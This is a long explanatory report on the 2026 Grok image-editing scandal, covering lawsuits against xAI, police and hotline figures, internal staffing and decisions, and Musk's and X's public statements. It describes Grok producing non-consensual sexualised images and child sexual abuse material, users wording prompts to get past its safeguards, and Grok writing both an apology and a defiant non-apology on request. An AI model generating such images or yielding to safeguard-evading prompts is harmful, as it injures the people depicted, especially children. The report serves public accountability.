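Eight days after St. Clair sued, a woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everybody in the same position, against xAI in federal court in San José, California. She had posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. She reported it to X. It stayed visible for three days, and she missed work while trying to get it taken down and worried that her colleagues would see it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

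Three more plaintiffs have since joined her, and KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes their allegations. A plaintiff from Ohio posted a photograph on 1 January, and Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. A man from New Jersey posted a shirtless photograph of himself on 4 January and found two altered pictures the next day. Both reported the images to X. The fourth plaintiff's case did not involve X.

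The first plaintiff's claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and unfair competition. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without their consent. If the court accepts that class, it will have to establish who consented, which the researchers also found hard to judge. Many members may not know they belong to it.

xAI first contested the plaintiffs' anonymity. In a filing of 15 May its lawyers argued that, leaving aside the picture itself, which would stay sealed, there was "nothing inherently stigmatizing" about revealing that a deepfake of the South Carolina woman existed. University of Georgia's *xAI Asks Court to Strip Alleged Grok Deepfake Nudes Victims of Anonymity* reproduces the passage. The judge, P. Casey Pitts, disagreed. On 30 July he let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, finding it reasonable for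 them to fear harm and retaliation, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

The company then asked Pitts to pause the case until related criminal proceedings ended, and to move it to Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas. According to KQED, xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X was "doing a form of judge shopping". Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that Pitts refused both requests in late September. So the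 class action remains in California, although the New York court had decided to send St. Clair's case to Texas.

The British claim also began with a public complaint about Grok. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, criticised the spread of deepfake pornography in January. Users responded by making fake pictures of her in a bikini and, according to a statement from her office in The Jerusalem Post, a video of someone drugging her in preparation for a sexual assault. If her account is right, users made the images to punish her for speaking, and none of the counts could measure that motive. She told AP (2026) that no stranger could get away with undressing her in public and that she saw no reason to allow it in a fake picture.

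Asato filed her claim at the High Court in London on 3 June. She relies on data protection law and on misuse of private information, a civil wrong in English law. The London law firm Slaughter and May notes that the court will therefore have to consider a developer's responsibility for its product through privacy law. Asato wants damages, a declaration that what happened was illegal and an order against further violations. In July she filed her detailed case and asked the court to bar Grok from generating non-consensual sexualised images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reported on 20 November that xAI had filed a defence denying liability.

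### Pictures made in private

St. Clair and the three plaintiffs who use X could see what Grok had posted, but people may never learn of altered pictures of them that stay on somebody else's phone or computer. The fourth plaintiff in the January class action learned on 26 February that police had arrested her father on charges involving CSAM. She alleges that he used Grok to alter photographs of her as a child so that they appeared to show the aftermath of sex between him and her. He did not share the pictures on X.

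Three teenagers from Tennessee brought a separate proposed class action against xAI on 16 March, also in northern California. They allege that a man who was friendly with one of them made sexually explicit pictures and videos of all three, using photographs she had sent him and others he took from a yearbook and social media. They also allege that he did the same to 18 other people and traded the results online (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). Police arrested him.

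He used neither Grok nor X. Citing law enforcement, the teenagers originally alleged that he had used another company's app, and that the app ran on xAI's model. They accused xAI of licensing its technology to app makers to "outsource the liability". In July their lawyers amended the complaint to say that the app relied on image tools from Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and added it as a defendant. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the new wording. An app can use more than one model, so the two allegations may both be true, but the change makes xAI's part in these pictures less certain. Stability AI said it had "implemented robust safeguards".

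The amended complaint also added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin. The Wyoming woman, who is in her twenties, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos of her from a single photograph taken when she was about 11.

American internet companies must report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. Her lawyers say xAI sent the center one report about her, in February, when the stepfather asked for a picture of a gang rape. They say the report included none of the images, and that xAI did not supply his IP address, even after officials had asked several times. The address could have helped the police trace him. Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing her, calls this obstruction of a police investigation. The center wrote in March that many companies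 leave out details investigators need, because the law does not require them. Ignoring repeated requests from officials would be harder to excuse. The stepfather died by suicide two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so no criminal trial will test this account.

The five plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking. They want compensation and stronger safeguards. xAI did not respond to NPR's requests for comment in March or July, and none of the coverage mentions a ruling. In August another woman took legal action, alleging that somebody used Grok to make CSAM from her childhood photographs (Chen, 2026, *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*).

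### Reports to police and hotlines

Police and hotlines also receive reports from people who never sue. Ireland's national police said on 14 January that they had about 200 investigations into images made with Grok. By 3 March they had 244, about half of which concerned child sexual abuse material. Some early accounts said all 200 involved such material, but the later breakdown makes that doubtful.

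The police can open an investigation after a single complaint, so these figures do not show how many of the pictures were illegal or whether Grok made all of them. The total reached 200 within weeks of the surge and rose by only 44 in the next seven weeks. That slowdown fits the fall in sexualised images on the public account after mid-January, although victims may complain late and the police may have closed some cases.

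Unlike police totals, hotline findings come from analysts who look at the pictures and apply a legal test. The Internet Watch Foundation's January finding about pictures from a dark web forum is therefore stronger evidence of illegality than any of the Irish figures, though the link to Grok rested partly on the users' own claims.

### The allegation that xAI trained Grok on abuse images

A survivor of child sexual abuse, suing as Jane Doe, filed a lawsuit against xAI in San José on 26 August, which drew wide coverage in September. A man abused her from before she reached school age and made images of the abuse, which have circulated online for about 20 years. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM, that Grok generated new abuse images of her, and that xAI then trained Grok further on its output. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) describes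 the possible result as a cycle in which abuse images are used to produce more. Her lawyers say the class could include thousands of people. They want damages and an order requiring xAI to destroy any CSAM it generated.

Jane Doe relies partly on hashes, digital fingerprints that child protection organisations compute from known abuse images to recognise them when they reappear. Her lawyers say in the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (2026) that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used hashes to identify AI-generated CSAM of her on X. She also relies on Grok's terms, which her lawyers argue allow anything posted on X to become training material, so Grok has probably absorbed abuse images posted there over the past year, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*.

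A hash match to a known series is good evidence that a picture depicts a living, identifiable person. With most AI-generated CSAM, as one of her lawyers points out, nobody can prove that the child is real. But a match does not show what Grok was trained on. Some hashing methods still recognise an image after modest changes, so a match would be expected if a user had uploaded an old abuse image and asked Grok to alter it. A picture generated from its training alone would be much less likely to match.

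The training claim therefore depends mostly on the terms of service, which may show that xAI was allowed to train on posts from X, but not that it used these images or failed to filter them out. xAI's records could settle the matter, and the plaintiffs may obtain them if the case goes forward. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not reply to the Guardian's requests for comment, according to a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. xAI also did not reply to CyberScoop.

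### Whether the user or the company is responsible

xAI set out its own view of responsibility by suing a user. On 14 July it filed a case in Texas against a man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleges that he made CSAM with Grok, in breach of its terms, by designing prompts to defeat the safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, writes that this appears to be the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI relies on a clause in which users promise to cover its losses from other people's claims, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* explains. The Irish Examiner reports that in late August xAI sued two users who were facing criminal charges, seeking to make them pay for the lawsuits their victims had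 brought.

Such a clause is a contract between xAI and the user. The person in the picture never agreed to it, so it cannot cancel her claim against the company. At most it determines who pays if she wins, and a man in prison may have no money. The suits are also awkward for xAI, because to win it has to establish that its users made CSAM with Grok, and Musk had said in January that he knew of no naked pictures of minors from it.

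There is still a serious argument for blaming the user, who chooses the victim, supplies the photograph and describes the picture he wants. People have long misused photo-editing software for the same purpose without anyone holding its makers responsible. But Grok makes the fake for the user, who would have to make it himself with ordinary editing software, and xAI decides which requests Grok will refuse. On the public route, the Grok account also posted the result.

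The product-defect theory focuses on xAI's choices. A design defect is a fault in a product's design that every copy shares, and in many American states the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible. Jane Doe's lawyers in the training-data case similarly argue that Grok's safeguards check the wording of a request for bad intent but leave the model able to produce the images, so some CSAM is bound to get through.

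The behaviour of other chatbots gives this theory mixed support. Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused a bikini request when NPR tried one in July 2026, so a safer design was clearly feasible by then. But NPR also notes that in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI had all updated their image tools in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. xAI can argue that the industry had no settled standard when the surge began, though that argument would be weaker against claims about nudity or children.

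Courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, or to award damages under product liability law where nobody was physically injured. They may be growing more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user.

In the American cases, xAI may also invoke Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why people can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. The protection does not cover content that the company helped to create, because the statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

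xAI could say that the user provided both the photograph and the idea, and that Grok is a neutral tool which carried out the instruction. The federal appeals court that covers California has asked in earlier cases whether a company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. On that test the plaintiffs seem to have the better argument. The original photograph of a clothed woman was lawful, and the unlawful part is what Grok added. The same court ruled in 2021 that Section 230 did not protect the company behind Snapchat from a claim about the design of one of its features. Its decisions do not bind judges in Texas, which gives both sides a reason to fight over where a case is heard.

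The trafficking claim in the Tennessee suit might survive even if xAI won immunity from other claims, because Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 to let some civil claims over sex trafficking proceed. But the plaintiffs would then have to prove that what happened legally counts as trafficking and that xAI knowingly took part in it, which is much harder than proving that Grok was poorly designed.

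None of the rulings reported so far in these lawsuits deals with Section 230, which does not apply to Asato's claim in London. Legislators can also put the duty directly on the provider. Minnesota did this by banning nudification tools, and a federal judge declined to block the ban in September (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

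## Evidence about the decisions made inside xAI

Altman's word "decisions" implies that people at xAI made choices, and the product-defect lawsuits depend on the same assumption. Users picked the photographs and wrote the requests. It is harder to establish what xAI's managers chose, because most of the former employees who have described it did so anonymously. A few documents and named witnesses support parts of their account, but one named witness contradicts an important part.

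The fullest account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published on 2 February 2026. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, spoke to people familiar with Musk's thinking and obtained internal documents. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to requests for comment.

### Sexual content as a product

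When xAI added image generation to Grok in August 2024, Fortune (2024) judged from the pictures Musk's fans were sharing that the "hands-off approach" was central to its appeal. The documents the Post obtained show that xAI went further in 2025, moving into sexual material.

That spring, xAI sent a waiver to its human data team, which oversees the workers who label Grok's answers to improve them. In it, the company asked the team to accept exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The Post has a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Some of the staff suspected that xAI was now willing to produce whatever kept users. The waiver would also make sense if the company only wanted to filter out such material, since somebody has to look at it first, but xAI's next products support their suspicion.

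xAI released Grok's animated companions in July. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained and verified source code from Grok's website in which xAI instructed Ani, an anime character, to be possessive, "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and "always a little horny". Its instructions for other companions aimed to hold the user's attention for as long as possible. Two anonymous sources said Musk was championing a new measure at the time, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. The code is strong evidence of intent because somebody at xAI wrote it, but it concerns invented characters, not photographs of real people.

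Imagine's Spicy mode, which followed within weeks, is more closely connected to the images. Musk promoted it publicly, posting in August that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, according to Gold's January 2026 CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it listed the mode among features "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. The word "designed" means the mode's looseness was intended. SpaceX also warned in the filing of "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", as quoted by Gizmodo. This warning is less revealing and is not an admission, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings and SpaceX wrote this one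 after the surge.

None of these documents permitted undressing real people in images. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and any sexualisation of children. But few people would call a picture of a woman in a bikini pornographic, so the rule about likenesses arguably did not cover many of the edits users were publicly requesting.

The evidence about real people comes from anonymous staff. Three told the Post that xAI originally advised workers to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to make it. Two said this rule had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nude images of people was fine. The same person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the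 time.

The 90% compliance rate is one worker's recollection, and no published logs support it. It is far above the 21% that Reuters counted on 2 January, but the Reuters figure is a minimum, and the worker may have been looking at requests from standalone Grok. Even if 90% is much too high, the account means that people inside xAI knew of the practice more than six months before the surge.

### Safety staff

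Two of the Post's anonymous sources said that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar teams. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, attributes the figure to internal documents, but the Post attributes it to these sources. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may not have been responsible for images. A small group of senior leaders, separate from this team, oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour.

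Gold names three senior employees who announced on X around early December that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a safety team working on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Because they made the announcements themselves, their departures are among the best-established facts in this part of the story. But Gold gives no reasons for the departures, and they may have had nothing to do with the images.

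Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, had fired him for raising safety concerns. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, also alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and that most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal. If the team had only two or three members, "most" may mean two people. When Ba left in February 2026, The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* described him as xAI's "research and safety lead". If both descriptions are accurate, xAI had put someone who considered AI safety useless in charge of it. But Kim is seeking damages, and according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, no court has tested his claims, and xAI and SpaceX did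 not immediately respond to requests for comment.

X was also short of staff. In November 2025, Wayt reported in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the company had laid off half of the engineers who ran its systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. That team had already shrunk from more than 100 people to fewer than 20 before the layoffs.

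Gold's sources said that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and two of the Post's sources said X's safety teams found it hard to work out whom to contact at xAI. X's main automatic check for CSAM relied on a database of known illegal images, so it would miss a new picture made from an innocent photograph. One of Gold's anonymous sources questioned whether xAI still used detection software from Thorn and Hive. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not reply.

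### Warnings before December 2025

Devin Kim says he first complained in December 2024, just after xAI released an image model. He says he told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few resources. His later complaints were about weapons and Grok's racial and political bias. His lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient", but he does not claim to have predicted that users would undress people in images with Grok.

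Two anonymous sources told the Post that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The messages are not public. If they exist, they would be far better evidence than anyone's memory of them, and plaintiffs could ask a court to make X hand them over.

There were also public warnings. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok answering requests to undress or edit photographs of women got more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. In September, Business Insider published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI employees, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Twelve of them said they had encountered explicit material in their work, including requests for AI-generated CSAM.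 Some said Grok had produced it, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit*.

In the same investigation, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, warned Business Insider about xAI's approach, saying that a company which does not "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" will face more grey areas. Unlike an image model that blocks all nudity, one that allows it must determine whether the person is an adult and whether they are real, and a mistake on either point can produce something illegal. Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said a company that does not draw that line has to take "really strong measures" to keep out anything involving children.

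xAI had not filed a single report with the center for 2024, Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, adds, although OpenAI and Anthropic had reported cases. Grok could make images for only the last few months of that year, so the missing reports are weaker evidence of neglect than they first appear. Tangermann also writes that in September 2025 xAI laid off 500 workers, including people in charge of data annotation. The company thereby lost some of the staff best placed to see what users were asking for.

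The last warning came in November, when The Information reported, as quoted by Gold, that staff at X feared Grok's image tool "could lead to the spread of illegal or otherwise harmful images". Within weeks, xAI extended editing to photographs already on X. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok.

### Musk's part

Former employees disagree about what Musk wanted. One anonymous source told Gold that Musk had "been unhappy about over-censoring" on Grok for a long time, and that at a meeting in the weeks before the surge he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine. A second source, who knew the situation at X, said staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk about inappropriate content.

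Former employees gave the technology site The Verge a similar picture in February. One said in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that "safety is a dead org at xAI". The Decoder relays another's claim that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) quotes a former employee as saying that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". These accounts agree, but readers can't tell whether CNN and The Verge spoke to different people. Ashley St. Clair, a named source, told the Post that Musk often showed her his messages telling xAI engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", internet slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think. She is suing xAI and fighting Musk over custody of their son.

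Devin Kim's lawyers give the opposite account, in which Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and Ba ignored him. They allege that Musk had to intervene in August 2025, when Ba misdescribed a model to avoid tests that EU law required. Kim reported directly to Musk at first and briefed him three days before losing his job, so he had some basis for judging. He also had a reason to describe Musk favourably, because he had asked Musk to reinstate him on the night Ba fired him. Musk did not answer.

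The two accounts may be compatible. Musk could have wanted tests for bioweapons and compliance with the law while treating limits on adult sexual content as censorship. The complaint offers some support for this, because Kim's lawyers trace the "MechaHitler" episode to clumsy instructions and note that Musk said he wanted Grok to reject anything he thought "woke".

Musk replied to the former employees that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). His reply does not contradict what they said about the safety team, and a company without such a team could say the same. xAI answered CNN's questions with an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

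### Failed safeguards, haste or a deliberate choice

Musk's explanation in January was that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes produces something unexpected, and xAI then fixes the bug at once. This fits part of what happened with standalone Grok, where users got past Imagine's safeguards against fake nudes. Pfefferkorn told PBS that effective safeguards are difficult even for a platform acting in good faith, though she could not see how Grok's worked. Some failures need no hacking. In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, Georges, whose team at AetherLab has tested Grok from outside, explains that a model can combine what it learned separately about children and about revealing clothes, and so produce an unlawful picture from an innocent-looking request.

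But Musk's explanation does not account for the public bikini edits. People asked for them in plain words, and the Grok account posted the results publicly for days. A safeguard against such pictures would have had to fail thousands of times an hour, so xAI more likely had no effective one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can have a system scan a picture for children and make the model more cautious when it finds a child. This slows replies, uses more computing and makes the model refuse some harmless requests, which is the kind of "over-censoring" Musk reportedly disliked.

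Haste and understaffing explain more, including the missing contacts between X and xAI, the reliance on a database that could not recognise new images, and the launch of a powerful editing tool in the month when three senior safety staff announced their departures. Speed was also Musk's declared policy. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that he told staff "what matters is velocity and acceleration" in a meeting that he made public, though that was in February, after the surge. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the share-sale filing, states that the company devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, work that includes far more than safety.

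A rushed launch might explain a week of problems, but it cannot explain why users had been able to undress women in images with Grok since May. xAI had hundreds of people labelling Grok's output and enough staff to build flirtatious companions, so the size of its safety team reflected its priorities rather than a general shortage of workers. One of The Verge's sources partly blamed Grok's turn towards sexual content on the company letting the safety team go. That probably doesn't explain how the turn began, because the companions and Spicy mode appeared before the departures in September and December.

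xAI was deliberately permissive, which explains those products, the changed labelling rule and the failure to act on months of warnings. It also had a commercial motive. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from Sensor Tower, a market research firm, showing that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than from 1 to 19 December. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. The downloads show that xAI gained users during the scandal, but not that anyone planned it.

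Some facts don't fit this explanation well. xAI's policy banned pornographic likenesses, and somebody at the company had built the restrictions on Imagine that annoyed Musk. On 1 January, when a user complained that the bikini feature worked on children, an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. No document or witness suggests that anyone at xAI wanted sexualised pictures of children.

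Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". These possibilities imply different degrees of blame, since removing a safeguard takes a decision, while failing to build one may be neglect. There is good evidence that xAI decided to allow adult sexual content in general, including its own code and SpaceX's description of Spicy mode. The evidence about pictures of real people comes mainly from anonymous accounts, which better support the view that managers tolerated a known problem than the view that they set out to create it.

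## What xAI and Musk said and changed

Statements about the images came from company accounts and spokespeople, Musk's posts on X, and Grok, which generated answers when users asked what had gone wrong. In the first days of January 2026, Grok's answers were the easiest to quote, and several newsrooms reported them as if xAI had issued them.

### Grok's "apology"

By 2 January, an apology in Grok's name was circulating on X. It described a picture Grok had made on 28 December of two girls, perhaps 12 to 16 years old, in sexualised clothing. It attributed the picture to "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok had written the apology at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out, and xAI had not posted it.

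Somebody had asked Grok for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026). When somebody else asked for a defiant non-apology, Grok wrote that too, calling the picture "just pixels" and telling people to "deal with it". The headlines were based on the apology. Newsweek wrote in its headline that Grok "Apologizes", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Reuters first led with "Grok says", then changed its headline and added better reporting.

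A language model writes text that plausibly fits the request, and a request for an apology implies that something went wrong, so the reply accepts blame. Neither of Grok's replies shows what anyone at xAI thought, and there is no sign that the model had information about the company's internal discussions. Even the factual parts may have come from the user's request, the surrounding thread or the news. Another reply, on 2 January, attributed the claim of "lapses" to "recent reports from sources like The Guardian", as quoted in Mediaite's *Musk’s Grok Says It Created Images Of ‘Minors In Minimal Clothing’*. Journalists who cited Grok as confirming the lapses were therefore partly citing other journalists. One Grok post also included a warning that xAI could face "potential DOJ [US Department of Justice] probes or lawsuits", a statement that a company's lawyers would be unlikely to approve.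 The picture of the two girls may well have existed, but confirming that would require the picture itself.

xAI's staff sometimes post from the Grok account themselves, which helps explain the confusion. In July 2025, they used it to apologize after the chatbot praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the team explained when the faulty update had happened and said it had removed the code responsible and was publishing the new system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model. xAI issued nothing comparable in the first days of January 2026.

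The closest any person came to an admission was the xAI employee's reply on 1 January that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Six days later, Techdirt wrote that there was "no evidence at all" that Musk or xAI thought anything had failed. That overlooks the reply, though one employee's answer to a complaint is not a company position.

xAI at first answered reporters' emails only with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Somebody at xAI chose those words, so they are better evidence of the company's attitude than Grok's apology is. The message is not a denial of any particular report, because it goes out whatever the question.

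### A warning to users, and Musk's jokes

X made its first official statement on Saturday 3 January, through its Safety account. It said it removed illegal content, including CSAM, permanently suspended the accounts responsible and worked with governments and police "as necessary". It added that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Musk made the same threat in almost the same words. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that X did not apologise for what Grok could do.

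The comparison with uploading leaves out the company's role, since Grok both made and posted the pictures. The warning also applied only to illegal content, so it didn't cover a man who had Grok put a colleague in a bikini in a country whose law covers only nudity. Later in the year, xAI likewise treated users as responsible when it sued some of them over CSAM they had allegedly made with Grok.

Musk treated the trend as a joke. On 31 December he shared Grok's picture of himself in a bikini, and on 2 January he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at one of a toaster in a bikini. Techdirt reports that he repeatedly reposted things people had made with Grok, including one in which a user mocked the undressing of women by having Grok add clothes to a scantily clad woman. Techdirt took this as encouragement of the abuse. His posts probably did encourage it, since he owned the network and was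 advertising the feature while women were complaining about it. They are weaker evidence that he intended to, because neither bikini picture showed a person who hadn't consented.

### The limit to paying users

Overnight between 8 and 9 January, the Grok account began answering image requests from non-subscribers with a link to subscribe and a fixed message, "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers." Like the apology, this message was text from Grok, but it was much better evidence because everyone got the same words and reporters could check them against what the account did. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Fortune asked about the change, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" and a representative of X said they were "looking into" it.

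The limit covered only requests made by tagging the account in a public post. A CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, explains that any user could still alter a photograph with X's "Edit image" button, and that standalone Grok still made images and videos for free. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* wrongly reported that most X users could no longer create images with Grok. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky".

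The argument for charging is that subscribers have given X their card details, so the police should find it easier to identify one who makes something illegal. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, said limiting use to subscribers might improve traceability and "marginally reduce volume", but she also called it "the monetisation of abuse".

Her estimate of the volume was probably too low for the public account. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of the account's images before the change. If they kept the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the limit would have cut the total by more than three quarters. Some of the people it shut out presumably moved to the free routes, where nobody outside the company could count them.

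Henry Ajder, a British deepfake specialist, also doubted that users could be traced. He told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender happens after the picture exists and doesn't change the model. Ashley St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. In her view, the limit left victims to report the pictures and police to spend resources tracing people.

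The argument is also weak because a card number added only a likely legal name on the public route, where everyone could already see the request and the user's account name. People using standalone Grok could make far more explicit material in private, and on 9 January they still did not have to pay. Card details also help the police only if the company hands them over. Lawyers for the Wyoming plaintiff allege that xAI failed to supply even an IP address when officials asked for one.

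Critics also objected that X was now charging for the same harm. A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the change "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service". St. Clair, who had been paying X $8 a month, called it "a money grab". She told Nolan that after she spoke out, X removed her verified status without notice or a refund.

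For the next five days this objection was hard to answer. X had not told subscribers that they could no longer use Grok to undress people in images, and the refusal message that everyone else received advertised a subscription. On 14 January X announced that it would block such edits for subscribers as well. After that, the charge that X was selling abuse depended on whether the block worked.

### The charge of censorship and "literally zero"

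Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said on 9 January that all options were on the table, including a ban on X. Musk replied the next day that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". His complaint had some force against a ban, which would have blocked a great deal of lawful speech, but it was not an answer to the narrower demand that Grok stop undressing people in photographs. Within days, X said it would make that change.

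Musk addressed the images most fully on 14 January, in a post that TechRadar reproduced. He wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that the number he knew of was "literally zero". He attributed any failures to "adversarial hacking". He also wrote that Grok makes images only when users ask, and that its operating principle is to obey the law of each country or state.

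Musk's denial was narrowly worded. "Not aware" covers only what he knew, so it could be true even if he had not looked. "Naked" leaves out bikinis, underwear and transparent clothing, the subject of most complaints about the Grok account, and "underage" leaves out adult women, who were most of the targets. Even if the denial was true, it left almost all the reporting about the public account undisputed. *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images* also points out that he did not deny the bikini pictures or other sexualised edits. *Musk claims Grok made “literally zero” naked child sex images* objects that he wrote as if a picture could be wrong only if it fully undressed a child.

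TechRadar thought Musk was rebutting a charge nobody had made. That is nearly right for the Grok account, but Musk wrote "generated by Grok", which includes the standalone app, and the charge had been made about the app. WIRED had already reported on sexual material from Imagine that appeared to show very young people, and the Internet Watch Foundation had found topless pictures of girls that forum users attributed to the tool. Musk may not have read these reports, or may have doubted that the pictures came from Grok. If he did not know of them, his lack of awareness is weak evidence of what Grok had made.

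His remark about obeying the law has a similar limit. In many places it is legal to make a picture of an adult in a bikini without her consent, so a chatbot could refuse every illegal request and still produce most of the images people complained about.

### The restrictions of 14 January

Later that day X's Safety account announced new restrictions. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* quotes the company as having "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content". The last phrase is much broader than the "illegal content" of its warning on 3 January. The main changes concerned pictures of real people:

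- **Editing.** X said it had taken technical steps to stop the Grok account editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW, the German broadcaster, reports that this applied to all users, including subscribers.
- **Generating.** X said it would also stop all users from generating pictures of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in places where that is illegal. It would do this by geoblocking, which means switching a function off according to where the user is.

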